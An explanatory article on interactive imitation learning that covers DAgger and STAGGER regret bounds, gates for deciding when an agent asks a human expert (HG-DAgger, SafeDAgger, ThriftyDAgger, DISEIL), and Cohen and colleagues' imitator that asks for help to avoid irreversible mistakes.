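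The expert's own policy gives probability 1 to every label, so its weight never falls. The weighted mixture must therefore give the whole sequence of labels a probability of at least 1/|Π|, which keeps its total logarithmic penalty at or below log|Π|, however many labels arrive. With a million candidates, the total is at most 13.8. The penalty log(1/p) is never smaller than 1 − p, the chance of disagreeing with the expert. So the learner can expect at most log|Π| disagreements in n labels, an average rate of log|Π|/n. Putting this in place of ε gives

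regret ≤ μH log|Π|/n.

If μ stays at 10, making the task ten times as long raises this limit tenfold. If μ grows in proportion to H, the limit rises a hundredfold, so DAgger's limit grows quadratically, like the original bound for cloning.

The formula assumes the learner can represent the expert. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) restates Ross and colleagues' result for the general case, where regret is at most μH times the sum of the best candidate's error rate and the online regret per round. More labels shrink only the second term. For example, if the camera can't see the potholes the driver steers around, the first term remains no matter how long the driver keeps labelling.

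### Whole runs: no general saving

The n in this bound counts runs in which the expert labels every state. Cloning with log loss has regret of order R log|Π|/n from n demonstrations. When each step earns a reward of up to 1, R equals H, and DAgger's regret bound is larger than cloning's by a factor of μ whenever μ is above 1. Labelling a complete run also takes at least as much expert effort as recording a demonstration.

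No algorithm can remove this disadvantage in every task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that cloning's worst-case regret, of order |S|H²/n, is unavoidable even if the learner can query the expert during its n runs. The learner still has to guess in any state it did not visit in training, and in the worst-case task, a wrong guess lowers its reward for the rest of the episode.

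That result depends on mistakes being hard to recover from. When μ is small, interaction does help in tasks with a countable set of states and a separate rule for each step. In *How to Guide Your Learner*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) give the number of runs needed to reach a regret of ε as order |S|H²/ε for cloning and μ|S|H/ε for DAgger. They also point out that recoverability often fails in risky environments, where one bad action can do serious damage.

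Foster and colleagues then proved a lower bound that holds even when μ is 1 and one policy serves every step. Their example has two states, two actions and two candidate policies. Each run starts in one of the states and stays there. One run in n, on average, starts in the rarer state, and the candidates differ only in what they do there. After n runs there is about a 37 per cent chance that the learner has never seen the rare state. If it then guesses wrongly, it loses only one point per step, but it does so at every step whenever that state comes up, so its average regret is a constant times H/n. The learner doesn't know it is making these mistakes, and asking the expert doesn't help, because the expert can't label the rare state until it turns up.

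Foster and colleagues show that this conclusion also holds for experts who vary their behaviour. If labels are counted in runs, no interactive method can beat cloning on every set of policies that the learner can represent.

Interaction can still save labels on particular tasks. In one of Foster and colleagues' examples, the expert makes a complicated, random first move and then a simple second move that can repair a bad first one. Cloning needs many demonstrations to learn the first move, while DAgger can get it wrong and learn the repair from a handful of runs. In another example, the expert never enters a certain state, but its action there would reveal which of two policies it follows. A learner that went there on purpose could identify the expert almost at once. DAgger doesn't do this, because it collects labels only for the states its current policy happens to reach. Foster and colleagues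 call both examples somewhat contrived, so the examples show that savings are possible but not how common they are.

### Single states: a saving when mistakes are cheap

In the two-state task, every image in a run is the same, so after the first label the other H − 1 add nothing. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang therefore count labelled states and propose STAGGER, an algorithm that uses one expert label per run. The current policy acts, the algorithm picks one visited state at random, the expert labels it, and the learner updates before the next run. At the end of training, the algorithm picks one of its past policies at random and uses it for a whole episode.

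The guarantee follows from the same argument about weighted candidates, but a single learner now serves all H steps and learns from every label. With N labelled states and a set B of candidate policies, regret is at most about

μH log|B|/N.

N here counts single labels, whereas n in the similar formula for DAgger counted runs of H labels each. Updating after every label also matters, because a learner that has to wait for a complete labelled run can need H times as many labels.

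At a cost ratio of c, the money for N interactive labels buys cN recorded expert steps, or cN/H demonstrations. Cloning's regret from that many demonstrations is of order RH log|B|/(cN). STAGGER's limit is lower when

c < R/μ.

The formulas leave out constant factors, so the advantage is clear only when c is well below R/μ, the condition Li and Zhang give.

Suppose a task has 1,000 steps worth one point each, so that R and H are both 1,000, and a wrong action loses at most 10 points. The break-even cost ratio is 1,000/10 = 100, so according to these bounds, interactive labels are the better purchase if each costs less than 100 times as much as a recorded step. The table shows how many labels are needed at different values of μ to limit regret to 10 points with a million candidate policies. Cloning would need about 1,400 demonstrations, or 1.4 million recorded steps, in every row.

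| Most a wrong action can cost (μ) | Labels STAGGER needs | Break-even c | Cost of the labels if c = 20, in recorded steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 1,000 | 28,000 |
| 10 | 14,000 | 100 | 280,000 |
| 100 | 140,000 | 10 | 2.8 million |
| 1,000 | 1.4 million | 1 | 28 million |

At c = 20, labels cost a fifth as much as demonstrations when μ is 10 and twice as much when μ is 100. When one mistake can ruin the whole episode, interactive labels have no advantage if they cost more than recorded steps. These figures compare upper bounds, which either method may beat in practice. Li and Zhang note that for μ = 1, on some tasks any method needs on the order of H divided by the target regret labels, which nearly matches STAGGER's upper bound. The minimum for other values of μ is still unknown.

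Li and Zhang also assume that running the agent is free, which is reasonable in a simulator. There, with two seconds per label and c at 20, STAGGER is the better choice for the 6,000-step drive as long as μ is well below 300, meaning the driver can always undo a mistake within about 30 seconds.

On a public road, somebody has to sit in the car. If the drive ends at the randomly chosen moment, each label takes about five minutes of riding plus two seconds of labelling. That makes c about 3,000, so STAGGER saves human time only if μ is below 2. Taking 50 labels from each full drive lowers the human time to 14 seconds per label and c to 140, so μ only has to be below about 43. Li and Zhang got comparable results with 50 labels a run in earlier experiments, so taking many labels from each run need not make them much less useful.

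### Starting from demonstrations

Most developers already have some demonstrations when they start collecting corrections. Li and Zhang's WARM-STAGGER uses both. It discards every candidate policy that disagrees with any recorded expert action, then runs STAGGER on the rest. Its regret bound is either roughly that of cloning with the demonstrations or that of STAGGER with the labels and the shorter list of candidates, whichever is smaller. The proof of the first bound is loose and may add a factor of up to H, which Li and Zhang conjecture a better proof would remove.

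The combination can also work better than either of its parts alone. In Li and Zhang's example, an agent walks along the edge of a cliff, where any wrong action makes it fall and never recover. Occasionally it ends up on a safe slope beside the edge. From there, the right action takes it back to the edge. A wrong action takes it to a rest area, which it can leave only if it knows how.

The expert never enters the rest area, so a cloned policy gets trapped there unless its demonstrations cover nearly the whole slope. STAGGER's early policies fall off the cliff before they reach many states worth labelling, a difficulty known as a *cold start*. With demonstrations that cover the edge, WARM-STAGGER needs only a few labels from the rest area. Its total cost is of order S + c for a task with S states. Demonstrations alone still leave a large regret at a cost of order HS, as does STAGGER at a cost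 of order cHS.

Li and Zhang simulated a version with 200 edge states, 1,000 slope states and 100 steps per episode. At c = 1, WARM-STAGGER did much better than both alternatives when it started from 800 recorded steps. When it started from only 200 recorded steps, it still had to learn much of the edge by falling off it.

### Evidence from simulated robots

Li and Zhang also compared the methods on four simulated MuJoCo robots (Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker). Each episode had 1,000 steps, and the expert was a neural network trained in advance. STAGGER matched or beat cloning on several robots with half as many labels. The results suggest it would still be worthwhile on Walker at c = 3. The gains were smaller on Ant and Hopper, which were easier to learn.

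The hybrid, WARM-STAGGER, used between an eighth and a half of the budget for demonstrations. At c = 1, it did about as well as STAGGER, except on Ant, where it did better. At c = 2, it was the best choice on all four robots if the share of demonstrations was well chosen.

On Ant and HalfCheetah, labelling whole runs was much less efficient than labelling single states, and in many cases it did worse than cloning. Early policies perform badly, but the expert still has to label their runs to the end. The gap was smaller on Hopper and Walker, where the simulation stops when the robot falls, so bad runs are shorter.

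These robots have continuous actions, which the theorems don't cover, and their expert was a program, so its labels took no human effort. Li and Zhang chose the values of c themselves. The tests therefore support using interactive labels when each takes two or three times the effort of a recorded step, well below the ratios of 20 in the still-image example and 140 in the supervised drive.

*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) separates the effect of the labels' source from the effect of their number. A robot trained on 26,373 labels from its teacher's runs succeeded in 66.7 per cent of 511 test scenes. With the same number of labels from states it had reached itself, it succeeded in 87.8 per cent. Cloning with 111,555 labels from the teacher's runs, about 4.2 times as many, reached only 78.8 per cent. Labels from the robot's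 own states would therefore have been the better choice in this task at any c up to about 4.2. The full DAgger procedure reached 90.7 per cent with 111,555 labels, and most of its gain came in the first of three rounds.

### What the theory asks of a human expert

In these proofs, the expert can label any state at any time and always gives the same label in the same state. People often can't meet these conditions, though a program can come close.

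Labelling a state is harder when the person isn't in control. A driver normally turns the wheel, sees the car respond and adjusts. In DAgger the car ignores the driver's command, and Liu and colleagues warn that losing this feedback is likely to make the labels worse. If control is mixed instead, with β at one half and ten steps a second, the driver's commands would take effect at random, about five times a second. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), constant switching of this kind makes the system oscillate and corrective input difficult for experts to give.

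Gao and colleagues note that adding corrections to the data helps only if they are accurate and cover the relevant failures. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) compares three automated experts and finds that DAgger gave meaningful gains mainly with the one that had full information. With the other two, it was only marginally better than ordinary cloning, and for one of them training took more than twice as long.

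STAGGER also needs someone to stay available between labels, because it updates after each one. In the worked example, a person could give its 14,000 labels in under eight hours at two seconds each, but if each update took a minute, someone would have to be on call for another 233 hours. DAgger asks for labels in large batches, so the person can leave between rounds, but it learns less from each label.

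The proofs depend most heavily on the assumption that the expert labels consistently. The expert's own policy keeps its full weight only because it predicts every label with certainty. If all the candidates are deterministic, one careless label gives that policy a probability of zero and permanently eliminates it. WARM-STAGGER would likewise discard the right policy if the driver made one mistake in the demonstrations. Neural networks trained in the ordinary way are less sensitive to such mistakes because they fit their data only approximately. People also change their habits over weeks of labelling, so their old and new labels for similar states disagree. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes ConformalDAgger, a method for detecting this kind of drift in the expert.

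## How can the agent decide when to ask?

DAgger has the expert label every state the agent reaches, but the agent learns little from many of those labels. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016), a network trained to imitate a driver in a racing simulator already steered close enough to the expert on 78 per cent of the training images. STAGGER needs fewer labels but picks the states to label at random, so most of its labels would go to images where the network already steers well enough.

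A *gate* is the rule or person that decides when the expert takes control or is asked a question. Calling on the expert too often wastes human time, but failing to do so when the agent needs help can let a mistake through.

### Leaving the decision to a person

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the human driver decide when to take over. The agent drives until the person thinks the car is getting into danger. The person then takes the wheel, steers back to safety and presses a button to return control. HG-DAgger adds only the actions from these takeovers to the training data. Because the person has full control during a takeover, they can feel how the car responds, which DAgger's labelling doesn't allow.

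Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with a stationary car about every 30 metres, in one lane or the other. Cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from the same policy, trained on 10,000 labels, and added up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two. On a real car with simulated obstacles, its policy had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger's policy had one collision and left the road once, and the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. The real-car results are weak evidence because the cloned and DAgger policies each drove only about a kilometre.

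This method requires someone to watch the whole time, including the long stretches when nothing goes wrong. Kelly and colleagues also warn that it is unsuitable where a person can't spot danger and react quickly.

They also used the takeovers to calibrate an automatic gate. Their policy was an *ensemble*, a group of networks that learn the same task separately, and they measured *doubt* by how much the networks' commands varied. They recorded the doubt at each takeover and set the threshold to the average of the last quarter of these values, which came from the best-trained policies. In simulation, the agent had about one collision per 1,650 metres when it started from states with doubt below the threshold, and one per 130 metres when it started from states above it. Doubt was therefore a useful sign of danger, but the threshold has to be set carefully, because raising it by a fairly small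 factor made the gate classify dangerous parts of the road as safe.

### Gates that run without a person watching

Zhang and Cho's method, SafeDAgger, trains a second network to predict from the current image, without asking the expert, whether the agent's steering differs too much from the expert's. The limit was a squared difference of 0.0025, which is a difference of 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1, or 2.5 per cent of the full range. When the network predicts a larger difference, the expert drives, and only those states are added to the training data.

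Zhang and Cho used a program as the expert in their tests. They gave SafeDAgger and DAgger the same number of labels. For DAgger, they labelled a random sample of the states its policy had visited. SafeDAgger's policy improved much faster and drove the test tracks perfectly after three rounds. Even the original cloned policy drove perfectly when the gate could hand control to the expert. The expert drove 7 per cent of the time on empty roads and 11 per cent in traffic.

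*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) lets the agent act only if the squared difference between the ensemble's average action and the expert's is at most a threshold τ, and the variance among the ensemble's actions is at most a threshold χ. Otherwise, the expert acts. Checking the first condition requires the expert's action, and *CubeDAgger* (2025) describes the expert as supplying one at every step. EnsembleDAgger therefore protects the robot during training but doesn't save much labelling. Menda and colleagues say that saving labelling was not their aim.

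The variance test can run without the expert, and it worked better than the difference test. On a simulated running robot, it produced better agents for the same loss of performance during training. On a pendulum-balancing task, the difference test let the agent act in scattered and often dangerous states where it happened to agree with the expert. *DropoutDAgger* (2017), an earlier version by the same researchers, gets its spread of actions from a single network using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

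A gate with a single threshold can switch control back and forth rapidly when the agent's error hovers around that threshold. LazyDAgger uses two thresholds to prevent this. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes how control passes to the human when the predicted error exceeds the upper threshold, and returns to the agent only when the actual error falls below the lower one. While the human is acting, the program can measure the actual error by comparing the human's actions with the agent's. Hoque and colleagues set the lower threshold to a quarter of the upper one.

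RND-DAgger measures only how unfamiliar the state is. It trains one network to reproduce the outputs of another, which has fixed random weights, on states from the training data. The trained network usually does this badly on states unlike those it trained on, so the expert takes over when the two networks' outputs differ by more than a threshold. This method doesn't need an ensemble of policies, but it may call for help in an unfamiliar state that the agent could handle easily.

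### ThriftyDAgger and its intervention budget

Hoque and colleagues argue that neither novelty nor predicted error is enough to decide when a robot needs help. A robot moving its arm through empty space can differ a lot from the human without doing any harm, while a small difference during a grasp can ruin the task. A grasp may also be very familiar and still go wrong often. ThriftyDAgger therefore asks for help when a state is either novel or risky:

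1. A person records demonstrations, and the developers train an ensemble of five policies, each on a different random resample of the data.
2. *Novelty* is the variance of the five policies' actions, averaged over the components of the action.
3. *Risk* is 1 − Q, where Q is a network's estimate of the chance that the robot will reach its goal from the current state, with a slight discount for taking longer.
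4. The robot hands over control if novelty exceeds a threshold δ_h or risk exceeds a threshold β_h.
5. It takes control back when the squared difference between its action and the human's is below δ_r and risk is below β_r.
6. After each episode, the program recomputes δ_h, β_h and β_r, then retrains the policies on the human's actions and Q on both human and robot data.

The user chooses a target intervention rate α instead of setting these thresholds by hand. The program collects the novelty and risk of the states the robot has visited and sets each handover threshold at the (1 − α) quantile. If α is 0.01 and there are 10,000 states, 100 lie above the novelty threshold and 100 above the risk threshold. The return thresholds are the median risk and the average difference between human and robot actions on the human's states. Because the median risk is much lower than the 99th percentile,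 the human keeps control until the risk has fallen well below the level that triggers a handover.

Either novelty or risk can trigger a handover, so the total rate can reach twice the target. Hoque and colleagues set a target of 1 per cent in their main simulation and measured rates of 1.15 per cent for novelty and 0.79 per cent for risk.

The task was to pick up a ring and place it over a cylinder. Every method started with 30 demonstrations, or 2,687 recorded steps, and then trained for 10,000 more steps shared between the human and the robot. The last two rows of the table show versions of ThriftyDAgger, each with one trigger removed.

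| Method | Handovers in training | Steps under human control | Successes alone, out of 100 | Successes with help, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24 | 17 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48 | 11 |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 57 | 20 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73 | 20 |
| Novelty only | 87 | 936 | 49 | 18 |
| Risk only | 60 | 2,555 | 49 | 12 |

ThriftyDAgger trained the best policy, but the human controlled the robot for 42 per cent of the steps even though the target handover rate was 1 per cent. The target limits how often handovers happen, not how long they last, and ThriftyDAgger's handovers lasted 49 steps on average, compared with 14 for HG-DAgger. Its policy therefore learned from 2.4 times as many corrected steps as HG-DAgger's, which may explain part of its advantage.

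Which method burdens the human less depends on how much effort each interruption takes. Hoque and colleagues define the burden as the number of handovers times the sum of a fixed effort per switch and the average length of a takeover. By this measure, ThriftyDAgger burdens the human less than HG-DAgger only if each switch takes more effort than about 61 steps of work. The measure doesn't count the other 8,295 steps, during which HG-DAgger's overseer watches the agent.

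Results on two other tasks were closer. In simulated block stacking, HG-DAgger's robot succeeded alone 56 times out of 100 and ThriftyDAgger's 52. HG-DAgger also used about a third fewer corrected steps. When a real surgical robot routed a cable around pegs, ThriftyDAgger's policy succeeded alone in 12 of 15 attempts, HG-DAgger's in 10, and the cloned policy in none.

### One person and three robots

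Hoque and colleagues also asked ten people to supervise three simulated robots doing the ring task. With the three automatic gates, participants played a card-matching game until a chime signaled that a robot needed help. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots instead. Each session lasted 350 steps, and every participant tried all four methods in random order.

| Average per session | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
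|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Human actions | 198 | 234 | 220 | 179 |
| Robot tasks completed | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Card pairs found | no game | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
| Seconds controlling a robot | 533 | 448 | 415 | 365 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80 per cent more tasks than with the next best methods, and participants found 58 per cent more pairs than with LazyDAgger. Participants spent about 40 seconds controlling robots per completed task with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 81 seconds with LazyDAgger. They found both methods less frustrating than the other two methods, and said SafeDAgger interrupted them repeatedly in very similar states.

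HG-DAgger required attention for the whole session, which averaged 793 seconds, though its sessions ran longer partly because the computer had to draw all three robots at once. The study supports using an automatic gate when one person supervises several robots while doing another task. But the study was small, and even with ThriftyDAgger, the participant had to control a robot for about half of the 350 steps.

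### A gate with a guarantee

These gates rely on thresholds that work in practice but don't guarantee that the agent is right when it chooses not to ask. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, derive a rule that does, under strong assumptions. The learner estimates the probability that the expert would choose each action. It then considers every candidate model that fits the earlier labels about as well as its current one, and finds how far their predictions for the current state differ from its own. Call the largest difference Δ. In the simplest version, the learner asks if

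p₁ − p₂ ≤ 2Δ,

where p₁ and p₂ are its estimates for the two most likely actions.

Suppose the car's estimates are 0.7 for steering left and 0.2 for going straight, a gap of 0.5. If Δ is 0.1, the true gap is at least 0.3, so steering left must be the expert's preferred action and the learner doesn't need a label. If Δ is 0.3, the order could be reversed, so the learner asks.

The number of queries depends on how clear the expert's own preferences are. Suppose that on the expert's path its preferred action always leads the next by more than ε in probability. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, Sekhari and colleagues' bound on the total number of queries is then

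H² d log|F|/ε²,

where F is the set of candidate models for each step and d is its *eluder dimension*. If some states on the expert's path have a smaller lead, the bound also includes H times the number of visits the expert would make to them. The number of episodes does not appear in the main term, so the agent asks less and less often as it gains experience.

The eluder dimension measures how many times a learner can be wrong about a new state after seeing the right answers for earlier ones. It is the length of the longest sequence of states in which, at each step, some candidate nearly matches the expert on all the earlier states but clearly differs on the next. If the candidates are weighted sums of ten features, the dimension is about ten, because labels for ten suitably different states determine the weights. If the candidates are a million unrelated rules, it can be as high as 999,999,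 since each label may eliminate only one of them. Neural networks can have an extremely large eluder dimension, in which case the bound doesn't guarantee any reduction in queries to the expert.

The guaranteed bound on queries can be large even when d is small. For a task of 100 steps with a lead of 0.5, a dimension of 10 and a million candidates per step, it is about 5.5 million. Labelling every state would take fewer queries than that until the agent had completed 55,000 episodes. The agent may need far fewer queries in practice. Sekhari and colleagues found that, on a simple pole-balancing task, their algorithm matched methods that always ask while making significantly fewer queries.

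No gating rule can avoid this kind of dependence in every problem. Sekhari and colleagues prove this for single decisions, using a quantity closely related to the eluder dimension. In one of their examples, any learner that makes fewer than √T queries in T decisions can have a regret of at least √T. With a million decisions, a learner that makes fewer than a thousand queries can have a regret of at least a thousand.

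They also found a case where interaction is essential. Their expert sometimes picks the wrong action, and the learner has to match what the expert would do without these slips. The number of demonstrations needed to learn this without interaction can grow exponentially with H. For example, an expert that picks its preferred action 62.5 per cent of the time gets through 20 steps without a slip only about once in 12,000 runs, so its demonstrations rarely show the later part of the right path. An interactive learner can follow the preferred actions it has learned so far and ask about the next one. Foster and colleagues found no general advantage from interaction because their learner only has to do as well as the expert does, slips included.

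### Mistakes the agent is sure about

Sekhari and colleagues' gate relies on the assumption that one of the candidate models describes the expert correctly. Past labels are very unlikely to rule that model out, so its prediction stays within Δ of the learner's. If none of the candidates is correct, all those that fit the data may predict the same wrong action. An ensemble gives even less protection because it compares only a handful of models. If the camera can't show potholes, five networks trained on its images may all predict driving straight when there is a pothole ahead.

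Menda and colleagues acknowledge that their variance test puts no limit on the size of an error in a familiar state. Their method treats familiar states as safe because experts usually keep away from danger. They note that this assumption fails when the expert must regularly pass close to danger to complete the task.

Kelly and colleagues found that the risk of collision per metre was 12 times lower when the agent started in a state with low doubt, but most driving may happen in such states. If 95 per cent of driving did, then at those rates about 60 per cent of collisions would happen there, and a gate based on doubt would not have called a human in those cases.

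The agent's own estimate of its chances of success is unreliable in unfamiliar states. Hoque and colleagues say that the risk network should be trusted only near states it has trained on, and their results support this. With risk as the only trigger for asking, 8 of the 20 test runs failed even though a person was available to help. With novelty as the only trigger, 2 failed. All 20 succeeded with both triggers, or with a person deciding when to step in, so a person could evidently have rescued the failed runs. Twenty runs is a small sample, and the robot may have caused some of these failures by taking control back too early.

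Some gates also get no feedback on the errors they miss. SafeDAgger collects expert labels only for states that its error predictor flags. If the predictor wrongly passes a state, the expert doesn't label it, so neither the agent nor the predictor learns from the mistake.

One remedy is to check a random sample of the unflagged states. If a person checks 300 of them and finds no errors, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the gate misses errors in fewer than 1 per cent of such states. An agent that rarely errs requires many more checks, because showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000.

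ThriftyDAgger decides when to ask partly by learning from the results of the robot's own attempts. Every 2,000 steps in the ring task, the robot attempted ten episodes by itself, and the risk network learned from whether the robot reached the goal. This can reveal a mistake the robot made with full confidence, if someone or something can recognise the failure.

### Choosing which failure to correct

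*DISEIL* (Khanal, A V and Rana, 2026) presents a method built around failed episodes. It points out that a gate decides when to call the expert but leaves to chance which failure the expert corrects and where the correction starts. An agent with one common fault and three rare ones may use most of a small budget of expert help on the common fault.

DISEIL first lets the agent practise and collects the failed episodes. In each one, it marks where the policy's prediction loss first stays high for several steps. If the loss never stays high that long, it marks the step with the highest loss, so an episode can still lead to a correction even if it would not have triggered the usual gate. It then groups the failures by features such as the object's position and orientation, the gripper's distance from the object and how far into the episode the trouble began.

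DISEIL looks at the largest groups of failures and picks the one with the most severe failures, giving less weight to kinds of failure it has already corrected. Language models turn the selected group into a request for a demonstration from a particular starting position. Before the expert sees the request, a program checks that the robot can reach that position and that the current policy can't already succeed from there.

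Khanal and colleagues compared DISEIL with several gates on five simulated tasks, each with two kinds of input. After 20 added demonstrations, DISEIL had the highest average success rate in all ten settings, though it tied in one. Its average lead over the best alternative was 2.8 percentage points. In the three settings where they varied the number of demonstrations, the lead was 9.1 points with 10 demonstrations, 2.9 with 20 and 2.8 with 40. Choosing which failures to correct therefore seems to matter most when few corrections are available.

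Grouping the failures contributed the most. In a small test, always choosing the failure with the highest loss, rather than grouping, lowered success by an average of 4.4 points, even though the policy predicted the individual demonstrations just as poorly. This suggests that the budget was used on several versions of the same problem.

It is less clear whether DISEIL saves human time. The expert was a person in only one of the five tasks, and the budget limited the number of demonstrations, not their length. DISEIL's demonstrations start earlier than a gate's would, so each may take longer. Each round produced one demonstration. Choosing the request added 1 to 21 minutes of computation per round, and in three of the tasks retraining and testing took another 13 to 25 minutes. DISEIL also needs an agent that can fail safely and restart from a chosen position, which is easy in a simulator but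 often impossible on a public road.

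## What if mistakes cannot be undone?

When a kart falls off the track in a racing game, it starts the next lap back on the road. The guarantees so far for multi-step tasks all assume restarts like this. The learner can lose no more than the reward range in a bad episode, and it can do better in the next one. A deployed agent often gets a single run, and one wrong action can lose it the reward from all remaining steps.

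In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) contrast a driving agent that gets a new car after every crash with one that has only one car. They also describe an agent that emails a software company's potential clients. Nobody can restart a relationship that the agent spoils, and Cohen and his colleagues doubt that any simulation could anticipate everything clients might need.

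Some mistakes are irreversible only for the agent. A robot arm can't retrieve an object it has pushed off the table, but a person can take the time to do it. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an algorithm that learns to detect and avoid states the robot can't reverse, so that nobody has to watch it constantly. But nobody can undo a fatal crash, so the correction has to come before the agent acts.

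Trial and error can't replace the expert when mistakes are permanent. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell). It can't find out which is which without risking Hell. Some theorists get around this by comparing the agent with the expert only in the states the agent has reached. By that measure, an agent in Hell does as well as the expert would, because all actions there are equally bad.

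### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator that learns during its only run. It works like this:

1. The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the expert. Each model gives the probability of every action after any history, and each has a prior weight.
2. Whenever the expert chooses an action, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. These updated weights are the *posterior*.
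3. It ranks the models by weight. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it.
4. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it.
5. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, the imitator asks the expert to choose the action.

Suppose a car has three possible actions and four models of its driver, and α is 0.01.

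| | Weight | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.700 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Model B | 0.250 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Model C | 0.049 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Model D | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Lowest among A, B and C | | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Model D has less than 1 per cent of the total weight, so the imitator ignores it. The lowest probabilities add up to 0.30, so the imitator asks the driver the remaining 70 per cent of the time. If the driver's answers later make model C implausible too, the lowest probabilities become 0.70, 0.15 and 0.05. These add up to 0.90, so the imitator asks only 10 per cent of the time.

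Suppose model A is correct. Before model C drops out, the car steers right 8.5 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if the driver made every choice. The imitator steers right by itself 5 per cent of the time. It asks the driver 70 per cent of the time, and the driver steers right in 5 per cent of those cases, which adds 3.5 percentage points. In general, if the imitator asks with probability q, an action is at most 1 + q times as likely as it would be with the expert in control, so an action the expert would never take still has a probability of zero. All this holds only while the correct model is on the plausible list.

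### The number of questions and the role of α

The value of α determines how unlikely a model must become before the imitator ignores it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the correct model, with prior weight w, stays on the plausible list for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, that probability is at least 99.9 per cent.

A smaller α is safer but leads to more questions, because more models have to agree. If the imitator asks with probability q at each step, the expected sum of q³ over an endless run is at most

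|A| (24/w + 12)/α³,

where |A| is the number of possible actions. The questions may never stop, but they become rarer. It follows from this bound that the number of questions in T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3), so a run a thousand times as long needs at most about a hundred times as many. The bound itself can be enormous. If α is a fixed fraction of w, halving w makes the bound about 16 times as large. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better bound is possible.

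They also prove that, for a run of a given length, as an event's probability under the expert approaches zero, so does its probability under the imitator, provided the correct model stays on the list. The theorem applies however bad the event is, but it assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it.

This guarantee is weak for merely rare events, because the 1 + q factors multiply over a long run. With three actions, w = 0.1, α = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the formula gives no useful limit on an event's probability unless the expert's chance of causing it is below roughly 1 in 10^400,000. The guarantee is more useful for things the expert would never do.

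In Cohen and colleagues' toy example, the agent needed far fewer questions than the bound allows. The expert works for a travel agency and recommends restaurants to three clients. For each request, she decides whether the restaurant should have vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local dishes and a photogenic setting. She chooses at random, with probabilities that suit each client. A client quits if the recommendations clearly don't match those probabilities, and some quit at once if a feature they always want is missing.

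The imitator had 531,441 models of the expert, and α was 10^−14. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it queried the expert an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients make requests in about three-eighths of the steps, so the expert handled about 4 per cent of the recommendations. The bound on the number of queries in this example is about 2 × 10^50, which is too large to be useful.

The example is easy in some important ways, since it has only three clients, their tastes never change, and the correct model is on the list. At step 1,000 of one run, the expert would have chosen a particular combination for the second client 22 per cent of the time. The lowest probability that any plausible model assigned to it was 11 per cent, so the imitator was still cautious about a client it had served many times.

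### The price of avoiding every mistake

The number of questions can be much larger when each answer rules out few models. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised this objection in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), michaelcohen's forum post presenting the imitator. Suppose there are a million equally plausible models and a million decisions. On almost every decision, all the models but one agree with the expert. On one decision, all the wrong models recommend the same disastrous action and only the correct model disagrees.

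Every decision looks the same to the agent, with one model disagreeing with all the others, so it has to ask every time. If it followed the majority instead, it would make only one mistake in a million decisions, but that mistake would be the disaster. Avoiding it takes a million questions in this example. When mistakes can be tolerated, as in the analysis of DAgger, their number grows only with the logarithm of the number of models.

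Cohen agreed that the worst case is this bad, and noted that his own bound is even worse. But he found the example far-fetched, because most wrong models would make obvious errors early and drop out. The difficult ones predict the expert accurately for a long time and then recommend something disastrous.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a way to ask less often when the expert is deterministic. Suppose such dangerous models have total prior weight at most ε, and the correct model has weight at least δ. If one action leads the other by more than ε in total weight, the dangerous models can't account for the lead, so the agent can act without asking. The agent then asks roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions.

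Christiano accepted this but thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2^100 or more. Cohen expected the correct model to be simpler than a dangerous one, which would make the ratio small. Both gave rough personal estimates, so it isn't clear whether this kind of caution is practical.

### When survival chances multiply

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of avoiding it for the whole run. Regret is the expert's chance of doing so minus the agent's.

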